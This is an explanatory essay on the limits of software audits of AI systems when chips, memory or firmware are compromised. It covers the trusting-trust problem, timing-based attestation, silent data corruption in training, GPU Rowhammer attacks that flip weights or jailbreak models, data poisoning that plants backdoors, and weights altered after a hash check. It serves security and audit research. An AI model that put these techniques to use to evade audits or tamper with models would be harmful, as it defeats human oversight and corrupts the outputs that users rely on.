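# Can auditing models and data secure an AI system whose hardware is compromised?

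## What does a software audit of an AI system rest on?

An audit of an AI system checks whether the system is what its builders say it is, and is usually done by people other than those builders. Most of this work happens in software. Auditors test how a model answers, inspect its weights (the numbers that make it up), read its training records and compare its files with a reference copy. A software-level audit is any check that examines the system's weights, data, code, logs or behaviour, but not the physical machine.

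A model's weights are the billions of numbers it acquires in training. Producing even a single word from them requires processors, memory and several layers of code, most of which the auditor never examines. The auditor's findings about the model apply to the running system only if that hardware and code work as their makers describe.

### The path of one request

When a user sends a question to a language model in a data centre, the serving software converts the text into tokens (the word fragments that a model works with), groups the question with those of other users and assigns it to a machine. The same software loaded the model earlier from a weights file on disk. The model in that file often differs slightly from the one the developer trained. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories,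 describes how operators shrink models before deployment. They may quantize them, storing each number less precisely (for instance, as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit floating-point number), or remove parameters that add little. An auditor who studied the full-precision weights has then studied a model that is similar, but not identical, to the one that answers the question.

The serving software runs the heavy arithmetic on an accelerator, a chip built for the matrix operations of neural networks, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). It calls a framework such as PyTorch, which calls libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, and these launch compiled kernels. Kernels are short programs, already translated into the accelerator's instructions, that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A driver, the part of the operating system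 that controls a particular device, passes the kernels and the addresses of their data to the accelerator.

An accelerator runs its own firmware before any kernel starts. Firmware is low-level code that is stored in a device and runs before and beneath the operating system. On an accelerator, it typically starts the chip, sets clock speed and power, and prepares the memory. The arithmetic circuits then read the weights from memory, multiply them by the numbers that represent the question, and write intermediate results back. They repeat this for each layer until there is a score for every token that could come next. The serving software picks one token, and the process repeats for the following token. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so several chips share the work and exchange partial results.

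The server board also holds a small separate computer off this path, the management controller (often called a BMC, for baseboard management controller), which staff use to administer the machine remotely. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, notes that it operates apart from the operating system and works even when the server is shut down. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, calls the controller's firmware "highly privileged" and warns that an attacker could use it to control a critical server while bypassing the usual security tools. The language model never uses this controller, and few people who audit language models have reason to think of it.

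A problem in one layer can also start in another. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on systems that combine several models, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers too often study the layers in isolation. They sketch an attack that begins with a malicious prompt and ends with altered weights in memory, without anyone physically touching the machine.

### What the audits inspect

The simplest audit checks the weights file. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different hash. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has built a standard for signing models on hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list with a private key. Anyone who has the matching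 public key can recompute the hashes and check the signature. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing service Sigstore, describes a scheme in which a short-lived certificate ties each signature to the person or training job that made it. A public log of signing events lets a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.

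A successful signature check shows that the files are the ones the signer signed. A model with a hidden flaw still passes if the flaw was there at signing. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the signature whenever the model is used, including when it is uploaded to a model hub or selected for deployment. Those two checks happen before the weights reach the accelerator, so they rely on the processor that computes the hash, on storage that returns the same bytes to the loading program as to the checking program, and on everything that handles the bytes afterwards. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models, also recommends that operators periodically compare the running model's hash with a reference hash, "ideally" through a hardware-enforced channel. This is hard during training because the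 weights keep changing, so there is no stable reference.

Records of training data also support the conclusion that a particular dataset, from particular sources and after particular filters, produced the model. This conclusion is fragile even when the hardware is sound, because very little poisoned data may be needed to corrupt a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off). To get that much past a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would have to insert some 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens on which a very large model might train. Compromised hardware adds a further problem. The records show what the storage held and what the training software requested, but the auditor has to trust that the accelerators computed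 the corresponding updates to the weights, and no others. Repeating the training may not settle the matter, because training as developers now practise it is not deterministic, and two runs without tampering can end with different weights.

In a behavioural evaluation, auditors send prompts to a system and study its answers. Their conclusions are limited by the time and access they had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, gives the example of a finding that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Unlike a hash check, an evaluation exercises the whole stack, so it would immediately expose a chip that garbled every answer. But auditors have to assume that the accelerators that served them compute in the same way as those that serve the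 public, and that the system processes untested prompts in the same way as tested ones. The second assumption is doubtful even on sound hardware, and Banerjee and Aarne think tests of outputs alone are unlikely to uncover a backdoor.

Auditors put more faith in examining the model's internals, which can often reveal backdoors that output tests miss. They analyse the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer. They usually study a copy of the weights and assume that the serving machines hold the same numbers in memory. Activations exist only while the model runs, and auditors rely on the accelerator's memory, its driver and the framework to read them. A fault in any of these could give auditors different values from those the circuits used.

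Logs cover much of the rest, including which code changed, who approved a release, and how many accelerators ran and for how long. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) compared such audit trails with the flight data recorders of commercial aircraft and found that AI had no standards for them yet. AI logs are usually less trustworthy than a flight recorder, which is a separate, sealed box, because they come from the same machines whose activity they document. They are then only as reliable as those machines' clocks, storage and firmware.

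*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system, mostly using the interface that outside programs use. The second takes months and adds partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and subsets of the training data. At the third, auditors stay for years and have the weights, the training data and detailed accounts of computing use, but the proposal still lists compromised hardware supply chains among the things they could not detect. Auditors examine the chips only at the fourth level, through signed reports from the devices about their own state (attestation) and destructive testing of samples. The proposal, published in January 2026, called the fourth level infeasible for now and gave late 2027 as a possible date if investment began soon. For the present, it recommends the first level for advanced AI in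 general and, as a near-term goal, the second for the leading companies, so an auditor who follows its recommendations will not examine any chips. Running the audit itself inside protected hardware does not remove the dependence on hardware either. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes this approach, says users must still trust the hardware's provider.

### Integrity, secrecy and the trusted computing base

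Integrity means that the system computes exactly what its owner specified. Secrecy, or confidentiality, concerns who can read the weights and the data. A chip that sends the weights to a thief but otherwise computes correctly breaks secrecy without changing any answers, while altering even one answer in a million breaks integrity and may leak nothing. Secrecy has had more attention so far. Banerjee and Aarne point to a well-known report by RAND, a US research organisation, on protecting model weights from theft, and find no equivalent framework for integrity.

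Their use of the word is broad and includes models whose training data an attacker has poisoned. The narrower sense is the useful one for hardware. When a poisoned model runs on a sound chip, the chip correctly computes what the weights specify, so the fault is in the model file, where an auditor has at least a chance of finding it. If the chip is at fault, the file can contain nothing wrong for an auditor to find.

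In security engineering, the trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, includes hardware, firmware and software. "Trusted" here means that the claim relies on a part, whether or not anyone has tested it.

How much a verifier must trust depends on the claim. To check that a file is the one its developer signed, the verifier must trust their own computer, the checking tool, the public key and the developer's care with the private key. Checking that a given answer came from that file means trusting every component on the request's path, the firmware in each one, and the management controller.

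Nobody has verified a base of that size from end to end. In 2020 Brundage, Avin and colleagues knew of tools that could prove properties of individual GPU kernels, but they called verifying the complete hardware base an ambitious goal. There is also good reason to expect flaws. In the NIST report *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios*, Mell and Bojanova (2024) observe that engineers create chips with software and put firmware and other complex code into them, though people often assume hardware is robust. They describe 98 ways a weakness in a chip could lead to a security failure, and add that many hardware bugs are difficult to repair because they are built into the silicon. Those 98 scenarios start from mistakes, but chips could also be sabotaged.

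### Compromised hardware

Hardware is compromised when an adversary has altered or can control a chip, memory, board or its firmware. During design, an engineer or an outside supplier of circuit blocks can alter the description of the circuit. An adversary can also alter the chip during fabrication, a risk that *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) attributes to companies outsourcing manufacturing to cut costs. When chips are assembled onto boards and boards into servers, someone can add or swap a part. An adversary can change the firmware remotely through an update, even years after delivery. Once the server is in service, technicians and the owners of the building have physical access to it.

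A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a circuit that alters its behaviour under chosen conditions. *TrojanLoC* (2025) divides it into a trigger, which detects the conditions, and a payload, which does the damage. Because the conditions are rare, ordinary functional testing is unlikely to set the trojan off. The paper also sorts trojans by whether they change what the circuit does, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. The first group bears most directly on integrity. Smith and Ingram write that a trojan in an accelerator could corrupt a model or insert a backdoor into it. Malicious firmware can have similar effects without any change to the circuit. An owner can replace firmware, at least in principle, but can get rid of a trojan in the circuit only by discarding the chip.

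How much an adversary can do with a change depends on more than its location. Banerjee and colleagues rank attackers by access, from a remote user of the system, through someone who controls its operating system and someone who can observe or share its hardware, up to someone who has the device in hand. A more useful measure for judging an audit is how much of the machine still works correctly, and three grades are enough.

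At the lowest grade of hardware compromise, faults are random and there is no attacker. A worn or badly made chip occasionally returns a wrong number, and if it raises no error, the result is silent data corruption. These faults don't depend on who is testing or what the test is for. At the middle grade, an attacker can disturb only part of the machine, such as a few memory cells, one accelerator among thousands, or the firmware of a single device. A check that runs through the sound parts may expose the compromised ones. At the highest grade, the attacker controls the whole machine, including every component through which an auditor could observe it.

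An auditor can read the weights back from an accelerator's memory and compare them with the signed file. This will very probably reveal a random fault that has changed a stored number. If an attacker controls only the arithmetic circuits, the weights will match but the answers will be wrong. Running the same prompt on a sound accelerator might reveal the difference. An attacker who controls the whole machine can return the expected weights regardless of what is in memory.

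Auditors can check whether a weights file matches its signature, or carries the marks of a known backdoor, on a computer of their own choosing, whatever the state of the suspect server. They cannot so easily use another computer to check claims about the running system, such as that it runs those weights, gives the public the same answers it gave the auditors, and keeps a complete log. Which of these claims can auditors still establish, and against which grade of adversary, if the layers beneath the software are not trusted?

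## Why can software not vouch for the machine it runs on?

An auditor checking whether a server has been compromised usually starts by running a program on it, which might hash a file, read back some memory or list firmware versions. The server itself computes the report, so an adversary who controls the server also controls the report.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose an auditor can only send programs and inputs to a machine and read what it returns. If a compromised machine can return exactly what a sound one would during the audit, the auditor's record will be the same for both. Any rule that bases its verdict on that record and passes sound machines will therefore pass the compromised one too. A more sophisticated test program does not help, because the compromised machine also runs that program and can return the expected results.

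The argument assumes that the auditor lacks three things. One is a clock that H doesn't control. Producing the right answers while also doing something else usually takes extra work, and such a clock might reveal the delay. The auditor can't rely on H's own clock, because H can report a false time.

The auditor also has no secret hidden from H. If the auditor could hide tests among ordinary requests, H could not answer correctly only on the tests. A key stored in a part of the machine that the adversary cannot read would also help. A fresh random challenge stops H from replaying an old answer, but H can still compute the right response once it receives the challenge.

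Finally, the auditor has no second device. If the auditor had even an ordinary laptop, they could use it to compute the correct answer to a small problem and compare that with H's answer.

The argument assumes that compromised hardware can appear sound whenever someone checks it, a strong assumption that fits only the most severe compromises. The argument therefore implies that software checks cannot guarantee detection of the most capable adversary, but they may still catch weaker ones.

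### A hash that matches

An auditor can run a hashing program on H, get a result that matches the published hash of a signed weights file, and still not know whether the accelerator uses those weights to answer users. H may have hashed the right file and loaded another, or returned the published hash without reading any file.

The auditor can rule out a stored reply by asking for a hash of the file combined with a fresh random number. To answer correctly, H must have the genuine file, but it can also have an altered one. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a server's disks have ample room for a second copy.

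An auditor establishes a fact at one moment and the system relies on it later, a weakness security engineers call a gap between time of check and time of use. A hash taken when a model's weights are loaded cannot detect later changes, yet the accelerator reads the weights again for every token it produces, perhaps for weeks after the check. Between reads, the weights usually sit in memory chips outside the processor because, as *BARE-AI* (2026) notes, they are too large to fit inside it. This exposes them to attacks that disturb stored bits.

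Checking more often shortens the gap but does not remove the circularity, because H could give the hashing program the genuine file while giving the arithmetic circuits the altered one.

### Thompson's compiler

Computer scientists encountered this problem in ordinary software long before anyone audited AI models. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, ACSAC 2005) traces it to work that Karger and Schell published in 1974. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it famous ten years later in his Turing Award lecture. He had read of the idea in an Air Force critique of Multics, an earlier operating system, which he cited as "Unknown Air Force Document" because he could not find the reference.

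Thompson's lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), is about compilers, which translate source code written by people into instructions for a processor. His argument has three stages, starting with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. He points out that such a program can copy any amount of extra material along with itself.

He then shows that a compiler can contain information that its source code lacks. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next. Suppose they want to add a symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. At first, they must write the number 11 into the source. After compiling that source, they can replace the number with the new symbol, because the new compiler already translates the symbol to 11. The source no longer contains the number, but every later compiler still translates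 the symbol correctly.

In the last stage, Thompson added a backdoor to a compiler. It mistranslated the Unix login program so that the program would accept a password known to him as well as the user's own. Whenever the altered compiler compiled a new compiler, it inserted both the login backdoor and the code that copied the backdoor into later compilers. He could then restore the compiler's original source code, and the backdoor would survive with no trace in the source. He tried this on a real system, and according to *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, the victim never noticed.

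Thompson's example shows that reading source code, however carefully, cannot establish what a machine executes. His own conclusion, that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves, is broader than the example supports. He used a compiler, but said he could have used any program that handles other programs, or even microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, where a well-placed bug would be "almost impossible to detect". In much the same way, inspecting a weights file cannot establish what a compromised chip computes.

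### A second compiler

In 2005, Wheeler proposed using a second compiler from an independent source to defend against Thompson's attack, and he developed the idea in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). For about two decades, many security specialists had assumed that the attack had no defence.

The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The resulting compiler should behave as the source specifies, although its bytes will differ from the suspect's because a different program compiled it. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the output should be identical, bit for bit, to what the suspect produces when it compiles its own source. A match shows that the source accounts for everything in the suspect compiler, so an auditor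 can then usefully read the source. Wheeler formally proved that the method works and demonstrated it on three compilers, including the widely used GCC.

The independent compiler can be imperfect, but it must be free of tampering that would affect this test, and the compilation must give the same output each time. The tester must also trust whatever does the comparison. When Gadi Evron (2009) remarked on a mailing list that the chain of trust could continue indefinitely until people take something on faith, Wheeler answered that "compiler" can reasonably be defined to include many other components. If it includes the processor, the test needs a second processor that the same adversary has not compromised.

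Wheeler's method thus drops one premise of Thompson's argument without refuting the argument itself. It applies only partly to AI. The programs that run a model can be compiled twice and compared in this way, but comparing two training runs proves little because training is not deterministic.

### Why a chip cannot be hashed

In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang argues that publishing a chip's design does not offer the same protection as publishing source code. People can rely on the Linux kernel without reading its 25 million lines, he explains, because experts review the code and hashes let users confirm that they have the reviewed version. Users can check the hash just before they run the program, which leaves little time for tampering.

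Helping to build Novena, an open-source laptop, made Huang more doubtful about hardware. He found that no modern computer starts without several pieces of closed firmware. Making that firmware open-source, or even designing a new processor, would not prevent tampering in the supply chain. Couriers and warehouse staff, as well as the factory and its suppliers, handle the machine before its owner does. Someone can even buy a product, tamper with it and return it to the seller for the next customer.

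The design files describe the intended chip. Showing that a particular chip matches them would require what Huang (2020), in *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem*, calls a "hardware hash function", and none exists. The best methods he knew of were to take the chip apart layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys it, or to image it with a microscope the size of a building. For a buyer, the time of check is therefore far from the time of use. Huang compares this to checking a file's hash on the server and only then downloading the file. Software hashes cannot verify the chip because the chip computes them, and a malicious chip could forge the result.

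Huang concludes in his post that open hardware is exactly as trustworthy as closed hardware. This seems too strong, since an inspector who has the design at least knows what to look for. In his more measured talk, *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, he calls openness necessary but far from sufficient.

Huang's own remedy is to build a device simple enough to inspect. Betrusted, a handheld device for secure messages and a few similar tasks, has a keyboard that users can check by holding it up to a light, and a display whose transistors they can see through a cheap microscope. Instead of an ordinary processor, it uses an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture. Placing that logic at random makes it harder for an adversary to know in advance which parts to sabotage. Huang still considers it impractical to check every transistor in the FPGA.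 An AI accelerator would be much harder to inspect, since even NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, has more than 50 billion transistors.

### Using time as evidence

Software-based attestation is the most direct attempt to check a machine without special hardware, and it seems at first to contradict the circularity argument. An early scheme, SWATT, has the suspect device read its memory in an unpredictable order and compute a checksum, a short value that depends on everything it read. A trusted verifier outside the device times the reply. Malicious code that has replaced part of the memory must check every read and substitute the original content where necessary, which delays the reply.

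Seshadri, Luk and colleagues (2005), in *Pioneer*, applied the idea to an ordinary PC. A second computer sends the PC a random number, and the PC runs a function that computes a checksum over its own instructions. The second computer knows the correct checksum and how long it should take. In the cheapest attack the team identified, tampering cost 0.6 processor cycles per loop of the function. They also allowed for an ideal adversary who saves 0.2516 milliseconds through an instant network connection and preloaded data. The number of loops *n* must be large enough for the cost of tampering to exceed that saving:

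*n* > *c* × *a* / *o*

Here *c* is the processor's clock speed, *a* the time saved and *o* the extra cycles per loop. At 2.8 GHz this gives about 1.17 million loops. The team set the minimum at 1.25 million and doubled it to allow for variations in the network. In tests from two places on a local network, their tampered version always exceeded the time limit, but so did 5 of 60 legitimate runs at one of them.

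For Pioneer, Seshadri and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the processor model, its clock speed and the memory latency, that the machine has one processor, and that no other computer helps it. They also assume that the adversary has not modified the hardware, and they expressly exclude attacks that use malicious firmware in network cards and disk controllers or a faster replacement processor. Pioneer therefore offers evidence about the software on a sound machine and does not address compromised hardware. Although a late answer may reveal tampering, an answer that arrives on time means little if the processor is not the one the verifier timed.

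Nor could the team prove that their checksum code was the fastest possible, and an adversary with faster code could use the time saved to cheat. Gligor and Woo (2019) addressed this with a mathematical model of a computer in which they could prove a minimum time and memory for a suitable checksum. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, built it on a small ARM board. The device computes

*H*(*v*) = Σ (*v*ᵢ ⊕ *s*ᵢ) × *x*ⁱ (mod *p*)

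where the *v*ᵢ are the words in memory, ⊕ combines two words bit by bit, the *s*ᵢ and *x* come from the verifier's random numbers, and *p* is a prime. The calculation occupies the fast memory so fully that malicious code must repeatedly move data to and from somewhere slower.

Making 500 passes over 192 kilobytes of memory took 9.59 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.185 milliseconds. Moving one word to the board's main memory on each pass added about 4 milliseconds, which the tests detected every time. One pass over all 4 gigabytes of main memory took 28 minutes. The paper's introduction lists hardware implants among the things timing can expose, but its threat model excludes adversaries who can modify the hardware, and the experiments covered only software tampering.

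Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, applied the approach to an A100, a GPU that data centres use for AI. Their function checked about half a megabyte in an average of 0.494 seconds. One added instruction raised the average to 0.498 seconds, just above the detection limit of 0.496. To know the right answer, the verifier had to repeat the calculation on an ordinary processor, which took 22 to 102 seconds. This version lacked a defence against one known class of attack. Verifying a version that had the defence and still kept the GPU fully busy took 8 to 39 minutes, which the team considered impractical.

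The A100 experiment also depends on trusting the hardware. Ivanov and colleagues include the CPU, the GPU and the GPU's driver in their trusted computing base. Their verifier runs on the same server, inside SGX, Intel's hardware for isolating a program from the rest of the machine.

Timing checks suit a small device with one processor, a fixed clock and a cable to the verifier. The owner can disconnect everything else and fill all the memory that malicious code might use. In a data centre, clock speeds vary with load and temperature, network delays make the measurement less precise, and thousands of similar chips could help a compromised one with the calculation. SAGE proposes checking several GPUs in one server in sequence, starting with the fastest, but each check would have to stay active while the next one runs. Doku and Dinda warn that firmware on modern x86 machines, the type in most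 servers, can interrupt the processor during a test, and that outsiders can rarely examine this firmware.

### What the premises leave open

Besides timing a machine from outside, an auditor could attach separate instruments to record its power use or network traffic. These measurements are useful if tampering changes them by more than they vary in normal operation, and if the instruments do not rely on H for their readings.

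Another possibility is a checker small enough to secure even when the main machine is not. *BARE-AI* proposes a monitor inside the accelerator that takes up a few kilobytes and checks tens to hundreds of megabytes of weights. The monitor is small enough for designers to duplicate and error-correct, which would be impractical for the weights. It still relies on trusted firmware for its settings, so an attacker who controls that firmware could defeat it. Cryptographic proofs could move the checker off the machine, but they would require much more computation.

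A second machine can repeat some of the work, as in Wheeler's method. Comparing the results is informative only if no adversary has altered both machines in the same way. Buying two servers of the same model from the same supplier is weak protection against that.

A trusted hardware component can hold a secret that the rest of the machine cannot read. *Attestable Audits* proposes that such a component sign a statement containing hashes of the weights and code, so that users can later verify that an answer came from the audited model. This reduces the chance that the model is changed unnoticed between audit and use, provided the component itself is sound.

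Physical inspection does not rely on H's reports about itself. Its weakness, which Huang identified, is that an inspector who destroys a chip learns only about that chip and has to argue that the ones still in service are the same.

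## What happens to an audited model when the hardware misbehaves?

Researchers have measured what happens to AI models when hardware fails by accident, when an attacker disturbs it, and when a supplier alters it on purpose. Some of the damage is obvious, such as when an image classifier starts doing no better than guessing. Other damage is slight or appears only on one chip, so an audit may miss it.

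### Accidental errors

In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta reported that some processors in their data centres occasionally returned wrong results without raising an error, a problem called silent data corruption. Google put the number at a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. At Meta, one core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. Software that used the result as a file size treated the file as empty, and data went missing. These were general-purpose processors, but accelerators can fail in the same way.

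The effect of a wrong bit depends on its position. FP16, a common format for model weights, uses 16 bits for each number. Apart from a few special cases, the number's value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

where *s* is the sign bit, *e* (the exponent) is a whole number from 0 to 31 and *m* is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. An error in the last bit of *m* changes the value by less than 0.1%. If the top bit of *e* turns from 0 to 1, *e* grows by 16 and the value becomes 2^16, or 65,536, times as large. A weight of 0.02 would become about 1,311.

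Training gives such errors many opportunities, because thousands of accelerators may work on one calculation for months. In its simplest form, a training step is

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η* × *g*

Here *θ* stands for the current weights, *θ*′ for the new ones, *g* for the gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest) and *η* for the size of the step. If a fault adds an error *d* to the gradient, the new weights are wrong by *η* × *d*. The fault may last less than a microsecond, but every later step starts from the wrong weights. When *N* accelerators average their gradients, one chip's error shrinks by a factor of *N*, but it also reaches every copy of the model. If 1,000 chips should return roughly the same value and one returns a value 65,536 times too large, the average is about 67 times what it should be. Developers often cap the size of each update, which limits the harm.

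*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traced these effects through individual calculations, single training steps and longer periods of training. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, stayed much the same, but the weights drifted away from the values correct hardware would have produced, and models on different machines converged to different solutions. According to the study, the cause is usually a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long use, so a chip that passed its tests on delivery may start to fail later.

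*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) examines which faults matter through experiments on LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults resembled harmless numerical noise. Others caused brief spikes in the loss, lasting changes in the weights, or invalid numbers that spread through the calculation. Repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious was an effective remedy.

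In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults while training two models of about a billion parameters or fewer. When a fault occurred while the model was making its predictions, its effect depended heavily on where it hit. Faults in the "queries" and "keys", the values that determine which earlier words a model attends to, threw the training run persistently off course. When a fault occurred while the software was computing gradients, its effect depended much more on the size of the numbers involved than on its location. Protecting the vulnerable calculations increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

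The models in the 2026 experiments were far smaller than today's leading ones, and deliberately introduced faults show little about how often real ones occur. Even so, an auditor should not treat a smooth loss curve or a valid signature on the weights file as good evidence that the hardware worked throughout training. Behavioural tests lose less of their value because the auditor is testing the model with the damage already in it. An accidental fault mainly undermines the claim that the model was produced by correctly running a particular program on a particular dataset.

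### Flipped bits in GPU memory

An attacker who can run programs on the same GPU as someone else's model may be able to cause errors deliberately. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a discrete graphics card. They exploited Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips in which heavy use of some cells can flip bits in nearby ones. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

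The team tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and found eight bit flips in four sections of its memory. They tried four of the flips on five image classifiers with FP16 weights. For each combination, they made 50 attempts, each aimed at a different weight, and reported the largest drop in accuracy. A single flip in the top bit of a weight's exponent cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. Two of the four flips hit less important bits, and neither lowered any model's accuracy by as much as 0.1 percentage points.

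The worst of 50 attempts overstates the effect of a typical flip, but only slightly for the damaging bit, where eight attempts were enough, on average, to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The models were less fragile with 32-bit weights because none of the flips hit that format's most damaging bit.

This kind of collapse is a serious nuisance, but it is hardly a subtle attack on an audit, since a few test images would expose it. Flips can also have more specific effects. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used them to jailbreak language models, making the models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

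Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, checked whether the first team's card was unusual. They tested 17 A6000s and found flips in 16. The number ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte, so results from one card are a poor guide to another of the same model. They found none in eight cards from NVIDIA's next generation, Ada. Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, found more than 1,100 flips in an RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

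The table shows how quickly the attacks improved. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) compiled the figures for flips per gigabyte from the five papers. The teams did not all use the same A6000, so some of the difference may come from the cards.

| Study | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Cards tested without flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | 16 | A100, RTX 3080 |
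| *GeForge* | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 18 | None listed |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | 45 | None listed |
| *GDDRHammer* | RTX A6000 | 758 | RTX 6000 Ada |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090, several Ada workstation cards |

The 2026 teams all used flipped bits to gain control of the GPU's memory and then of the host computer, which goes beyond spoiling a model's answers. Hu and colleagues needed about a minute on average. Their attack and GeForge work only if the IOMMU, the part of a computer that limits which memory an attached device can reach, is off. That is the default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The GPUBreach attack succeeded with the IOMMU on.

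*GPUBreach* shows that an attacker who controls the GPU can read another program's cryptographic keys and copy a language model's weights. In its experiments, changing library code in the GPU's memory cut the accuracy of several models from as much as 80% to 0% without changing the weights. An auditor who wants to know what a GPU is computing therefore has to check that code as well as the weights.

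These results also show that one grade of compromise can lead to another. The attacker starts at the middle grade, able to disturb only a few memory cells, and ends up controlling the host's operating system and any software check that runs there.

### What error correction prevented

The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores check bits alongside the data. In the common type, any two valid blocks differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the damaged block is still closer to the original than to any other valid block, so the memory can restore it. After two flips, the block may be equally close to several valid blocks, so the memory can report an error but can't repair it. After three, it may be only one bit away from a different valid block, in which case the memory "corrects" it to that block without warning.

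Every flip in the GPUHammer experiment was isolated, so error correction would have repaired it. Lin and colleagues found that error correction slows AI workloads by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6.5% of the memory. Partly for that reason, it is off by default on these cards. The GPUBreach team found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with error correction off.

*GPUThor* produced so many bit flips that some fell close together. With error correction off, the team found 387 pairs of flips across four cards that error correction would have detected but not repaired, and two triples that it would have missed. They then switched error correction on in one of the cards, an A6000, which reported 94 errors it could not repair, roughly one an hour, and missed one more. They could not run this test on the other three cards, which were in a cloud whose operator did not let customers switch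 error correction on.

Error correction turned nearly all of the errors it couldn't repair into visible failures, which is what an auditor concerned with integrity would want. But the card kept running briefly after it detected an error, and the team used both the reported errors and the silent one to take over the host. An attacker could also use the reported errors to disrupt the GPU, since each one forced a reset. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes takeovers on all four cards with error correction enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

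NVIDIA confirmed the original problem in 2025. It advised customers to turn on error correction, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported. When NVIDIA learned of GPUBreach in November 2025, it said it might update its notice. Google paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward. After the GPUThor team showed that error correction was not enough, NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026.

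None of the five teams reported bit flips in a GPU with high-bandwidth memory, such as the A100 or H100. That is reassuring for companies that train and run the largest models, but it doesn't prove these GPUs are safe, because the teams tested only the A100 and the A30. *GPUHammer* also cites laboratory tests that flipped bits in an older version of this memory outside a GPU, and notes that built-in error correction may have hidden single-bit flips in the A100.

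The attack also works only in some settings. To tamper with a victim's weights, the GPUHammer team needed to share a GPU with the victim and have their data in the same section of memory as the victim's. Companies can prevent that version of the attack by giving each customer a whole GPU or strictly dividing a GPU's memory between customers. However, an untrustworthy program that the company itself runs could still use the GPU to take over the machine.

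### Weights changed after verification

An attacker who already controls a server's software or firmware may be able to alter a model by writing new weights directly into the server's memory, which is less awkward than flipping bits. The security firm Eclypsium examined this possibility in an October 2026 report, which Geller (2026) summarised in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* for the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

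In a demonstration with NVIDIA, Eclypsium changed weights in memory after the system had verified them, exploiting the gap between time of check and time of use. The changes altered a model's forecasts and medical advice.

Eclypsium lists the operating system, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and attached devices among the places from which someone could interfere with a running model. Geller describes the host machine as the easiest target. The report also warns that a small change could lead a model to write insecure code, such as code with weaker checks of a website's identity. Such a change would be much harder to notice than GPUHammer's ruined classifiers, because the model would still answer most questions normally. To catch it, an auditor would have to ask the right kind of question while the altered weights were in memory.

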